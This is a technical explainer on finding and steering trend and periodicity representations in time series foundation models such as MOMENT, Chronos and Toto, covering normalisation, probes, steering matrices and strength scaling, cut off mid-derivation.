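# Steering trend and periodicity in pretrained time series models

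## How pretrained time series models turn a history into a forecast

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly passenger counts. Forecasters have traditionally fitted a separate statistical model to each series. A time series foundation model is a single neural network that developers train on a large, mixed collection of series and then apply to new ones with little or no further training. Steering changes such a model's output without changing its weights. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector to its internal state. For example, adding a vector that separates cyclical series from flat ones gives the output a cycle.

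Most steering work on these models deals with trends and cycles, and one formula covers both:

y(t) = a sin(2πt/P + φ) + mt + b

Here t counts time steps. The slope m is the trend, the amount the series gains or loses per step, and b sets the level. The period P is the number of steps in one full cycle, the amplitude a is the height of a peak above the middle of the wave, and the phase φ sets where in its cycle the wave begins. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) generate the synthetic series in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* from this formula with φ = 0, so every wave begins at the same point in its cycle. Their waves have amplitude 50 and period 128, their levels are random values between −30 and 30, and their rising series have slopes of 0.5 to 1 per step.

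### One series through MOMENT

*MOMENT* (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model from Carnegie Mellon University whose pipeline is simple enough to follow with numbers. The model, also called MOMENT, accepts 512 values at a time. For example, a wave with a = 50, P = 128, no trend and b = 20 completes exactly four cycles in that window.

The model first normalises the window by subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. For this wave, μ is 20 and σ is 50/√2, or about 35.4, so the normalised wave is √2 sin(2πt/128). The model keeps μ and σ for later.

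MOMENT then cuts the 512 values into 64 patches of 8. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, 1,024 numbers long in the largest version, and the model adds information about the patch's position. A patch is MOMENT's token, the unit the rest of the network processes. One cycle of the example wave covers 16 patches.

The 64 vectors then pass through 24 transformer layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets every token's vector take in information from the other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector by itself. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes an update and adds it to the running vector, so that roughly

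h(after layer i) = h(before layer i) + update(i)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A single pass through the largest MOMENT model produces 24 × 64 hidden states (layers × tokens) of 1,024 numbers each. Steering is easy to carry out because every layer already adds a vector to this sum, and a researcher can add another in the same place.

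An output head, here a small final network, turns each of the 64 vectors back into 8 values. The model multiplies these by σ and adds μ to return them to the original units.

MOMENT outputs a reconstruction of the same 512 steps it received. During training, Goswami and colleagues replaced 30% of the patches with a placeholder vector and penalised the squared error on those patches, so MOMENT learned to fill gaps. To forecast, a user replaces the original head with one that joins all 64 vectors and maps them to future values, then trains the new head. When a steered MOMENT with its original head produces a cycle, the cycle is therefore part of the reconstructed input window, not a forecast of later steps.

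### Chronos and Toto

Amazon's *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) adapts language models to forecasting. It divides each series by s, the mean absolute value of its history, without subtracting anything, then rounds each scaled value to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. Each bin is a token, and two more tokens, for padding and the end of the series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. The main versions use T5, a transformer whose encoder turns the history into hidden states and whose decoder uses those states to generate the forecast one token at a time.

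At each step the decoder outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program samples a token, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats. It then converts the sampled tokens to bin centres and multiplies them by s. Many sampled paths together make a probabilistic forecast. Ansari and colleagues used 20 paths to estimate its quantiles.

The bins limit the trends and cycles that steering can add. No forecast can leave the range from −15s to 15s, which cuts off a steep enough trend. A small wave on a high level loses detail. For a wave of amplitude 1 around a level of 50, neighbouring bins lie about 0.37 apart in the original units, so the whole swing from trough to peak covers only five or six bins. Within these limits, Chronos can continue basic patterns without steering. In tests on synthetic series, it continued linear trends and sine waves accurately, but it struggled with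 exponential growth and tended to underestimate a trend when the history was short.

*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) presents Toto, a decoder-only model from Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. A single stack of layers, with no separate encoder, processes the patches in order. The information at each patch comes only from that patch and earlier ones, and the model is trained to predict the next patch. Toto normalises each patch using a running mean and standard deviation computed from the data up to the end of that patch, because using the mean of the whole series would leak information about later values into earlier patches. The same value can therefore enter the network as different numbers early and late in a series. The head outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions, which are bell curves with heavy tails that allow for spikes.

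| | MOMENT | Chronos-T5 | Toto 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | encoder-only | encoder-decoder | decoder-only |
| Token | patch of 8 values | one rounded value | patch of 64 values |
| Tokens per cycle when P = 128 | 16 | 128 | 2 |
| History length in training | 512 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Output | the input window, gaps filled | sampled future values | distribution over the next patch |

As the third row shows, a single Toto token contains half of a 128-step cycle, so the cycle's shape is already visible there. A Chronos token is one number, so the hidden states contain no cycle until attention has combined many tokens.

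### What normalisation hides

In the MOMENT example, the normalised wave was √2 sin(2πt/128), which contains neither the 50 nor the 20. The same wave with amplitude 5 around a level of 1,000 would have entered the layers as identical numbers. MOMENT's normalisation also turns any rising straight line, steep or shallow, into a climb from about −1.73 to 1.73. When a series is only a trend, the layers therefore receive its direction but not its steepness.

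Normalisation preserves the relative sizes of a series' components. When the 50-unit wave is added to a trend of 0.75 per step, the trend inflates σ, so the wave reaches the layers with a height of about 0.46 instead of 1.41. Goswami and colleagues report that MOMENT cannot distinguish vertically shifted series, which follows from the normalisation. They also report that its hidden states reflect amplitude, which is possible only if the series contains something else, such as noise or a trend, against which the amplitude can be measured. Wiliński and colleagues looked for the place in the network where MOMENT separates series of different amplitude and found none. They suggest normalisation as the likely reason.

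Chronos removes less information from the series. Dividing by s preserves the ratio between the series' level and the amplitude of its wave, so multiplying the series by ten leaves its tokens unchanged, but adding ten to it changes them.

Steering usually starts from a constant series, which needs special handling during normalisation. Subtracting the mean leaves zeros, and the standard deviation is also zero, so normalising would mean dividing zero by zero. The common remedy is to include a small positive number in the denominator; Cohen and colleagues add 0.1 under the square root. Every constant series then enters the layers as the same row of zeros, whatever its level.

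To convert its output back to the original units, the model multiplies it by the same small denominator, so a steered wave that is sizeable in normalised units shrinks to a fraction of that height. Chronos scales a positive constant series to a row of ones and multiplies the output by the series' level, so a steered wave on a series at level 30 would be ten times as tall as the same wave at level 3. In both cases, the wave's height in original units is a poor measure of how strongly the steering vector acted on the layers.

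### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. According to the linear-direction hypothesis, some concepts, meaning describable properties of the input, correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving a hidden state along the direction for "rising" would make it resemble the hidden state of a series that rises more steeply or more clearly. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can find a concept's direction by comparing examples and then add it to hidden states.

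Goswami and colleagues showed early on that MOMENT's hidden states vary in an orderly way with trend, frequency and phase. They fed the model families of sine waves that differed in one property at a time, such as a frequency running from 1 to 32, and projected the resulting vectors onto two dimensions, where the changes were visible. This does not show that each property corresponds to a straight direction in the hidden states. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, test that more directly. A single straight direction cannot fully represent phase, because a wave shifted by a full cycle is the same wave, so a path that follows increasing phase has to curve back to its start.

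Steering vectors come from research on language models. Subramani and colleagues coined the term in 2022, after experiments on recurrent networks in 2019. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts that the original aim was to make a model output one chosen sentence word for word. The researchers kept the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, fixed and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would produce the sentence. Vectors injected in the middle layers recovered nearly every sentence.

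The team subtracted the mean vector for negative restaurant reviews from the mean for positive ones and added the difference while the model ran. Multiplying the difference by 0.5 or 1 left a sentence calling the desserts bland unchanged, but multiplying it by 1.5 made the sentence call them tasty. Subtracting the difference instead turned a sentence of praise negative but also made it repetitive. Subramani cites later work, including Turner and colleagues (2023), that dropped the search and operated directly on the model's activations.

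In 2024, *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models* used synthetic series to locate concepts in MOMENT and introduced periodic patterns into constant signals by intervening during inference. Wiliński and colleagues extended the approach to Chronos in 2025.

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (November 2026) reported that ci-proto XL, which replaces attention over time with a linear recurrence, had the best results of any foundation model on the 100 tasks of fev-bench. The other standard benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has entries that include forecasting agents and ensembles. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) places the pretrained model TimesFM-3 in the leading group on that benchmark when it averages errors geometrically.

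Most research on model internals still covers older models. Even *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026), from October, probes Toto 1.0 and MOMENT. Newer models differ in design as well as accuracy. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) halves the patch to 32 values, compresses extreme inputs with an inverse hyperbolic sine, and predicts nine quantiles for all future patches in a single pass, whereas Toto 1.0 predicted one patch at a time. A steering vector is specific to one model's hidden space, so the published vectors do not transfer to newer models, and it is unclear whether the method does. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test on newer models, in which trend and periodicity directions were added to the final-layer hidden states of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 and the forecasts stayed largely flat.

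## Finding where a model represents trend and periodicity

To steer a model toward a trend or a cycle, a researcher must first find hidden states that differ between series with and without that property. MOMENT-Large, the largest version, has 24 × 64 = 1,536 locations to search. Wiliński and colleagues searched them with linear probes, which classify a series using a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If a probe can separate waves from flat lines, the hidden states contain a direction that separates them.

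### The localisation procedure

The search uses synthetic series so that the researcher knows exactly which properties each one has. Wiliński and colleagues generated flat, rising and falling series, plain sine waves, and sine waves with a rising or falling trend. They ran each series through the frozen model and recorded the residual stream after the feed-forward part of every layer.

For each pair of classes, such as sine against constant, they trained a separate probe at every layer and token, plus one per layer on the average over all tokens. The training objective was the Fisher criterion, which rewards a probe for moving the two class means apart while keeping each class tightly bunched. They then sorted the series by the class each probe predicted and computed the linear discriminant ratio (LDR) between the two groups:

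LDR = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances within each group. The formula takes one number per series, such as the probe's weighted sum.

Suppose that at one location three sine waves score 4, 5 and 6, and three flat series score 1, 2 and 3. The means are 5 and 2 and each variance is 2/3, so the LDR is 9 / (4/3) = 6.75. At a second location the waves score 2, 5 and 8, and the flat series score −1, 2 and 5. The means are the same, but the scores are more spread out and the two groups overlap. Each variance is now 6, so the LDR falls to 9/12 = 0.75.

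The last step is to rescale all the ratios so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and plot them as a heat map of layers against patches. Rescaling makes locations within one map easy to compare, but it hides how good the separation is, since ratios from 0.01 to 0.02 produce the same picture as ratios from 10 to 20.

Sorting series by predicted class instead of true class inflates the ratio. Even a probe that has learned nothing and splits a single normal distribution of scores at its mean gives an LDR of about 3.5. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of class separation unless the probe is also accurate.

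### The maps for MOMENT-Large

Wiliński and colleagues found that the classes separate at particular layers and patches. They concluded that telling a sine wave from a constant requires the whole series, while the first and last patches are enough to tell a rising trend from a falling one. They found no clear location for amplitude.

The trend result closely follows from the input. After normalisation, a rising line and a falling line differ by about 3.4 on average in the first patch and by only 0.05 in the 32nd. Before any layer has run, the classes are therefore far apart at both ends of the series and almost identical in the middle. The map shows where the classes differ, but it is weak evidence that MOMENT has computed anything about trend.

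The sine map has a different problem, because in the settings that Wiliński and colleagues list, plain waves differ only in level, which normalisation removes. The waves therefore become identical to one another before they enter the layers, as do the flat series. The variance within each class would then be almost zero, and rounding errors would determine the ratio. The maps may rest on noisier or more varied series than the list describes, and the amplitude comparison must have used other ranges. With the listed settings, though, the map compares one wave with a flat line, so it cannot show where MOMENT represents periodicity across different periods and phases.

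### Slopes and frequencies

Recovering the number behind a series, such as its slope, is a stricter test than sorting series into two classes. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, ran this test on frozen Chronos and MOMENT models. They used seven concepts:

- autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous one
- level shifts
- random walks
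- linear trends
- changes in variance
- sums of sine waves
- time-warped sine waves, which are stretched in some places and compressed in others

They averaged each layer's hidden states over all tokens and fitted a linear regression to predict the concept's parameter. Errors were low for trend slopes, level shifts and autoregressive coefficients, and for most concepts they stopped falling after about the second layer. Changes in variance were easier to recover in deeper layers. The parameters of the summed and warped waves were the hardest to recover. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every concept.

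Pandey and colleagues standardised each trend series, which removes the steepness of its slope but preserves how clearly the line stands out from the noise. Over 100 steps with noise of standard deviation 1, a line with a slope of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the noise hides it. A line with a slope of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 2.9 and is obvious. The probe can distinguish the two slopes by that difference in clarity.

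Slope appears early because the least-squares slope of a series is a fixed weighted sum of its values. A linear probe computes such a sum, so it can recover slope without any processing by the model. But if waves can start at any point in their cycle, the average value at each time step is zero at every frequency, so no weighted sum of the raw values can recover frequency. The model has to process the values non-linearly before a linear probe can read frequency.

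*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports probes on nine models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3, that fit this account. A linear probe recovered trend slope almost perfectly from the raw input and from early layers. For frequency, the same kind of probe scored near zero on the raw input, and in seven of the nine models it did best on a layer past the midpoint.

Other results suggest that frequency is easy to recover with a probe. *Aionoscope* (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) probed 37 systems on synthetic series, the hardest of which mixed three components. On these mixtures, the median system's R², the share of a parameter's variation that the probe explains, was 0.907 for the frequency of a sine wave, 0.629 for the slope of a linear trend, 0.349 for the wave's amplitude and 0.023 for its phase.

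Part of the disagreement with Pandey and colleagues comes from the task, because a sum of several sine waves has several frequencies to recover, while each sine component in Aionoscope has one. The frequency range also matters, since Aionoscope's sine waves go up to 0.45 cycles per step. If the frequencies are spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.907 still leaves a typical error of about 0.04 cycles per step. A probe that scores well on this test can therefore still confuse a 128-step cycle (0.008 cycles per step) with a cycle of about 21 steps (0.048 cycles per step).

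The phase result is weaker evidence about what the models represent. Chemeris and colleagues point out that averaging over tokens can remove phase information, so a failed probe does not prove that the models lack it. Their probes also predict phase as a plain number from 0 to 2π, although phase is circular.

### Steering to a chosen period

These results suggest that steering toward "a cycle" is more promising than steering toward a cycle of a specific length, such as 90 steps. The presence of a component is easy to read. In Aionoscope, 32 of the 37 systems scored above 0.9 at detecting which components a series contained, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact period is much harder to read. A steering vector built from 128-step waves also contains only that period, so scaling it up pushes the hidden states further toward that wave and gives no reason to expect a shorter cycle.

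Steering by a fixed amount along a frequency direction, if one exists, would change long periods more than short ones. Period is the inverse of frequency, so an increase in frequency that shortens a 128-step cycle to 64 steps would shorten a 16-step cycle only to about 14. Pandey and colleagues suggest non-linear steering that depends on the input as future work, which would suit a property that the model represents along a curve in hidden space.

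Patching can also make some frequencies harder to identify from a model's hidden states. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort sine waves into frequency bands from the hidden states of Chronos-Bolt-tiny, a small Chronos variant that reads patches of 16 values. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all four decoder blocks and lower at the output layer, where it averaged 0.957. It dropped at a few isolated frequencies, including the one with a period of exactly 16 steps. Every patch of that wave contains the same values, so the model receives a sequence of identical tokens. This doesn't fully explain the drop, because accuracy stayed high for some other waves that also repeat exactly from patch to patch.

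A model may also continue a cycle without representing its frequency as a direction. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads in Chronos that copy stretches of the history into the forecast. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer.) Removing just one of these heads can break the copying. When a forecast repeats its history this way, its period depends on how far back the head copies from. A flat history contains no cycle to copy, so a steered cycle on a flat series would have to come from a different mechanism.

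### Redundancy across layers

Choosing a layer to edit is difficult because neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same information. Wiliński and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran the same series through a model and collected the hidden states of two layers in matrices X and Y, with one row per series. With each column centred on zero, the linear version is

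CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the series in the same pattern, up to rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

In heat maps of CKA between all pairs of layers, Wiliński and colleagues picked out blocks of similar layers by eye:

| Model | Blocks of similar layers |
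|---|---|
| MOMENT-Large | 1–5, 9–18, 19–23 |
| Chronos-Large | 1–4, 5–9, 10–13, 15–22 |

Some of this similarity comes from the residual stream itself, since a small update leaves the hidden states almost as they were.

Small updates can still matter. Wiliński and colleagues tested the blocks by keeping the first and last layer of each and skipping the rest. MOMENT-Large filled gaps in exchange-rate series slightly better without layers 20 to 22, with its mean absolute error falling from 0.125 to 0.111. But without layers 10 to 17, its error on electricity data nearly doubled, from 0.372 to 0.716. After fine-tuning, a version with all three blocks pruned made forecasts about as accurate as the full model's, so the remaining layers can compensate if they are trained further, which steering does not do.

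Bao and colleagues removed whole layers from Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai. In all five, removing middle layers changed the forecasts least, and removing the first or last layers changed them most. Removing 28% of TimesFM 2.5's attention heads and two of its feed-forward networks raised its scaled forecast error on GIFT-Eval by only 6.12%. Chronos-Bolt kept its performance with half of its feed-forward networks removed, while Toto was much more sensitive to removals.

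This suggests that the exact layer used for steering matters little within a redundant block, because layers that contribute little to the stream should leave an added vector largely intact. The choice between the middle of the network and its ends should matter more. Layer maps based on other tools, such as the counts of seasonality features in *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), could help with that choice.

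Redundancy can also undo an edit, because later layers may restore what the edit removed. Pagani and colleagues looked for this by erasing the linear information that separates low from high frequencies in Chronos-Bolt-tiny. With waves of 2 to 250 cycles per window, the typical error in the frequency of the generated series rose from 137.71 to at most 140.75. They attribute the small increase to redundancy between layers and to non-linear coding. However, the test could show little additional damage, because the unedited model was already almost as inaccurate as one that always produced a frequency of zero, which would have an error of about 145.

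### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model added anything to what was already in the input or that the forecast depends on that information.

*What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* tests both points by comparing probes on Toto with classifiers trained directly on the raw input. The probes were better at identifying how often a series was sampled, with a classification score of 0.766 against 0.633 (the maximum is 1), but far worse at identifying how many variables it contained, with 0.471 against 0.961. Wiliński and colleagues' maps lack this comparison, which would be especially useful for the trend result at the first and last patches.

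The second test replaced hidden states in Toto's last layer with hidden states from series that were about to become bursty, meaning about to spike far from their usual level. A probe for future burstiness responded as intended in all five splits of the data, but on average, fewer than half of the forecasts were burstier than forecasts made with hidden states from a randomly chosen series.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test for trend and periodicity, generating pairs of histories that differed only in slope or only in frequency. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change implied by the generating formula. In the table below, readability is the probe's correlation with the true value, relative to the correlation for an ideal estimator given the formula. A response of 1 means the forecast changed by the expected amount, 0 means no matching change, and a negative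 value means it changed in the wrong direction.

| Model | Slope: readability | Slope: response | Frequency: readability | Frequency: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
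| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

How well slope can be read from a model barely predicts how the model uses it. Eight models have near-perfect readability scores, yet two of them barely respond to a change in slope and three respond in the wrong direction. In TimesFM 3, slope is hard to read linearly, but the response is almost exactly correct. For frequency, readability and response rise together across models, but the best response is only 0.64.

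Yang and colleagues also calculated, for each input, a small edit to the hidden state that would produce the correct change in the forecast. These edits worked almost perfectly. However, the changes that a new slope or frequency actually caused in the hidden states had a median cosine of only 0.028 to the effective edits. That is hardly better than chance, since two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's hidden states for two classes of input, so it can separate the classes cleanly and still lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the forecast.

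## Building a steering matrix and adding it to the hidden states

Wiliński and colleagues steer with class differences of this kind, which can be computed without training. They compute a separate one at every layer and token and call the full set a steering matrix.

### From two classes to a matrix

To build a matrix that adds a cycle to a flat series and then apply it, a researcher takes these steps:

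1. Run many flat series and many sine waves through the model, and record each token's hidden state after each layer.
2. At each layer and token, take the median hidden state of each class. The median here works number by number: the first number is the median of all the first numbers, and so on.
3. Subtract the flat median from the sine median. For layer i this gives S_i = M_i(sine) − M_i(flat), with one row per token.
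4. Stack the S_i for all layers into the steering matrix S.
5. Run a new series through the model. After each layer, replace the hidden states h_i with h_i + λS_i before the next layer starts.

A trend matrix uses rising series instead of sine waves. For MOMENT-Large, the full matrix contains 24 × 64 × 1,024 numbers, or about 1.6 million. Each row belongs to one token position, so a matrix fits only one window length. MOMENT always takes 512 values, so this doesn't constrain it, but a Chronos history can be shorter or longer than the series used to build the matrix.

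A toy model with one layer, one token and two numbers per hidden state shows the arithmetic. Suppose three flat series produce the states (1, 0), (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1), and three sine waves produce (1, 2), (1.1, 2.4) and (0.9, 1.6). The medians are (1, 0) and (1, 2), so S = (0, 2). Applying S to the second flat series gives:

| λ | Calculation | Steered state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.1) + (0, 2) | (1.2, 2.1) |
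| 0.5 | (1.2, 0.1) + (0, 1) | (1.2, 1.1) |
| −1 | (1.2, 0.1) − (0, 2) | (1.2, −1.9) |

With λ = 1, the second number moves into the range of the sine waves' values, and with λ = 0.5 it moves about halfway there. The first number stays at 1.2 in both cases because the classes have the same average first number.

According to Wiliński and colleagues, a negative λ reverses the effect, so the same vector can increase or decrease a signal's magnitude. In the toy model, subtracting S from the sine state (1.1, 2.4) gives (1.1, 0.4), which is close to the flat class. Subtracting S from a flat state gives a state unlike either class. Subtracting a trend from a flat series still makes sense, since the opposite of rising is falling, but a flat series has no cycle to remove. If the model encodes the wave's values linearly, a negative λ should produce the same wave upside down.

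### Mean, median and medoid

Wiliński and colleagues also built matrices from class means and found no notable difference in the steered output. Outliers normally affect the median less than the mean. If the third sine state in the toy model were (0.9, 7), the second numbers of the sine states would have a mean of 3.8 and a median of 2.4.

In MOMENT, the published settings make the plain sine waves identical after normalisation, so their mean and median are the same.

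The choice between mean and median could matter more in Chronos. Some of the flat series have positive levels and others have negative levels, which Chronos's scaling turns into rows of 1 and rows of −1. The mean hidden state then lies between the two groups. The median falls in the larger group, so one extra series could move it to the other group. Using only positive levels would avoid this problem.

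The team's first version of the method, in *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, used a medoid, the member of a class closest to all the others. Separation between flat series and sine waves peaked at layer 18 of MOMENT, but steering at a single layer worked less well than steering throughout the model. Of the four strategies compared, applying the medoid at every layer worked best.

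A medoid might work better than a mean partly because the amplitudes in that experiment are sampled between −1 and 1, so about half of the waves start by going down. If the hidden states encode the values linearly, the upward and downward waves largely cancel in the mean. A medoid is the hidden state of one real wave, so it avoids this cancellation. This explanation is based only on the settings, and no experiment has tested it separately.

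### When steering amounts to a swap

The 2025 settings have a further consequence for MOMENT, which follows from algebra. If normalisation reduces each class to a single series, then S₁ is simply the difference between two runs of the model. Adding it to a flat series with λ = 1 gives

h₁(flat) + [h₁(wave) − h₁(flat)] = h₁(wave)

The later layers depend on the input only through these hidden states, so they compute what they would have computed if MOMENT's input had been the wave. MOMENT then reconstructs the wave whether or not it has a general direction for periodicity. A cycle that appears on a flat series at λ = 1 is therefore weak evidence for the linear-direction hypothesis.

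Other strengths and inputs make better tests because they produce hidden states that match neither class. The 2024 paper includes one such test, which applies the flat-to-sine matrix to series with linear and exponential trends.

The swap is complete after the first layer, so the additions at later layers overshoot the target. After layer 2 the hidden states equal those of the wave, and adding S₂ moves them one more full class difference away from the flat series. It is therefore unclear why steering at every layer should work better than steering at one. One possibility is that overshooting makes the wave taller and easier to see, since a steered wave on a flat series shrinks when MOMENT converts it back to the original units.

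### Why each token has its own vector

Wiliński and colleagues had to steer every token, because steering only one did not produce the intended output. This is unsurprising in MOMENT, since changing one token gives the later layers one patch of wave among 63 flat patches. The output head also turns each token's vector into that token's own 8 values, so the other 504 values can change only through attention.

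Researchers usually steer language models by adding the same vector v at every position, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the standard rule as h + αv. In MOMENT, a shared vector would push every patch toward the same 8-value shape, unless the later layers used position information to vary it. A 128-step cycle spans 16 different patches, and a matrix with one row per token can push each patch toward its own shape.

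Zhou and colleagues use a single shared direction. They take hidden states from only the last time step, subtract the median state for white noise from the median state for sine waves, and scale the result to length 1. They add it at the final layer during the first step of generation.

| | *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts* | Wiliński and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes for a cycle | sine and flat | sine and flat | sine and white noise |
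| Class summary | medoid | median | median |
| Vectors | one per layer and token | one per layer and token | one in total |
| Layers steered | all | all | final layer |
| Unit of strength | class difference | class difference | average length of a hidden state |

Zhou and colleagues' negative result on Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 came from adding a direction at the final layer. No later layers could develop that direction into a cycle, so the experiment tested only whether the output head responds to it. A full steering matrix might still work on those models.

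### Choosing the strength

Wiliński and colleagues advise keeping λ between 0.1 and 2.0 and starting at 1. Below 0.1, the change is often too small to see in the output. Above 2.0, it pushes hidden states outside their usual range, and the output can become meaningless. MOMENT worked well with λ = 1, but Chronos needed about 0.1, so the recommended starting value is about ten times too high for Chronos.

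One problem is that λ has no common scale across models. It counts class differences, and a class difference can be large or small compared with the hidden states it is added to. Zhou and colleagues instead use

h′ = h + αEv

where v is the direction with length 1, E is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α is 0.2 or 0.5 in the synthetic experiments. With α = 0.2, the addition is a fifth as long as a typical hidden state in any model.

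*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, applies a similar rule at several layers. It multiplies each vector by the median length of that layer's hidden states and then by 1 − layer/31, so the addition shrinks with depth. At the default strength of 0.30, the addition is 30% of the median length at layer 0, about 15% at layer 16 and zero at layer 31.

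Scaling by length makes strengths comparable across models, but the same relative strength can still affect models differently. Zhou and colleagues' own model, EIDOS, produced clear trends and cycles at the same relative strengths where Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 did not.

### How additions build up over the layers

A steering matrix adds a vector after every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. The total change at the end could therefore be much larger than expected from λ alone, which might explain Chronos's smaller λ. The argument below is a calculation, not a published result.

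Suppose every layer passes an addition on unchanged, and the steering vector is the same vector s at each of L layers. The change after the last layer is then

λs + λs + … + λs = Lλs

If every layer had the same steering vector s, steering all 24 layers of MOMENT-Large with λ = 1 would add a total of 24s. Real steering vectors differ from layer to layer, but they overlap. A difference that arises in layer 1 stays in the residual stream and forms part of S₂, S₃ and the later vectors, so adding all of them counts that difference many times.

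Depth alone cannot explain the tenfold difference in λ between the two models. The Chronos-Large encoder has 24 layers, the same number as MOMENT-Large, and steering the 24 decoder layers as well would only double the count. Chronos would need about 240 layers to account for the difference.

The assumption that layers pass additions on unchanged is also doubtful. Each layer's update depends on its input, so a small addition δ to that input leaves the layer as δ + Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the update responds to small changes in the input. The addition passes through unchanged only if Jδ is zero. The layer removes part of the addition if Jδ points against δ and amplifies it if Jδ points the same way.

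Research on language models supports both outcomes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers injected a vector and measured how much of it remained after each later layer. The amount decayed exponentially, and the hidden states turned back toward their original direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers remove earlier ones. However, *Chaos in reason* (2026) argues that the residual connection lets a disturbance persist and eventually grow, even though normalisation limits the size of each layer's input.

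If each layer keeps a share r of what earlier layers passed on, the total change becomes

λs(1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−1)) = λs(1 − r^L)/(1 − r)

For 24 layers, r = 0.5 gives about 2λs, r = 0.8 about 5λs and r = 0.95 about 14λs. Two models of equal depth can differ tenfold, but only if r differs greatly between them, for example if it were 0.5 in MOMENT and 0.985 in Chronos. Repeating the measurement from *Detecting the Disturbance* on both models would show whether r differs that much.

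If later layers do remove additions, that would be a reason to steer at every layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) does this in language models by adding aligned vectors at successive layers, so that the residual stream cannot return to its unsteered course between layers. Removal by later layers would also help explain why models tolerate large additions. *MoRFI* (2026) steers language models to recover knowledge after fine-tuning, and its best additions were on average 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the shift that fine-tuning had caused. The overshoot did not appear to hurt recovery.

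Normalisation can also make overshooting less harmful. In the toy model, one full step takes the flat state (1, 0) to (1, 2), and 24 steps take it to (1, 48). Rescaled to length 1, these become about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.02, 1.00), which are fairly close even though the second shift is 24 times as large. However, after 24 steps the first number, which described the individual series, is almost zero.

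*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a formula that leads to the same conclusion for a single steered layer. The final hidden state is h + αv + R(α), where h is the hidden state just before the injection and R(α) is the sum of all later updates. Because each layer normalises its input, R(α) stays bounded while αv grows with the strength α. At a high enough strength, the final state points almost entirely along v, whatever the input was. This fits the meaningless outputs that Wiliński and colleagues describe for large λ.

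Other explanations for the value of 0.1 remain. The class difference may be larger relative to the hidden states in Chronos than in MOMENT. Chronos also feeds each sampled value back into the decoder, so a change in one forecast step can affect every later step, whereas MOMENT produces its whole output at once.

### A concept of periodicity or a stored waveform

All the sine waves in the 2025 settings share one period, amplitude and phase, so they peak and dip at the same tokens. A matrix with one row per token could encode that one waveform and impose it on any input. The output would then gain a cycle even if the model had no general representation of periodicity.

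A simple linear model, again an analysis and not a published finding, separates the two possibilities. Let the hidden state at token j for a wave with phase φ be

h_j(φ) = c_j + p + w sin(θ_j + φ)

Here c_j is the hidden state for a flat series, p is a part that all waves share regardless of phase, and w is the direction that encodes the wave's current value. The angle θ_j is the token's position in the cycle. Each MOMENT token covers eight values, so it would need eight sine terms, but the argument is the same.

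With φ = 0 for every wave, subtracting the flat class gives

S_j = p + w sin θ_j

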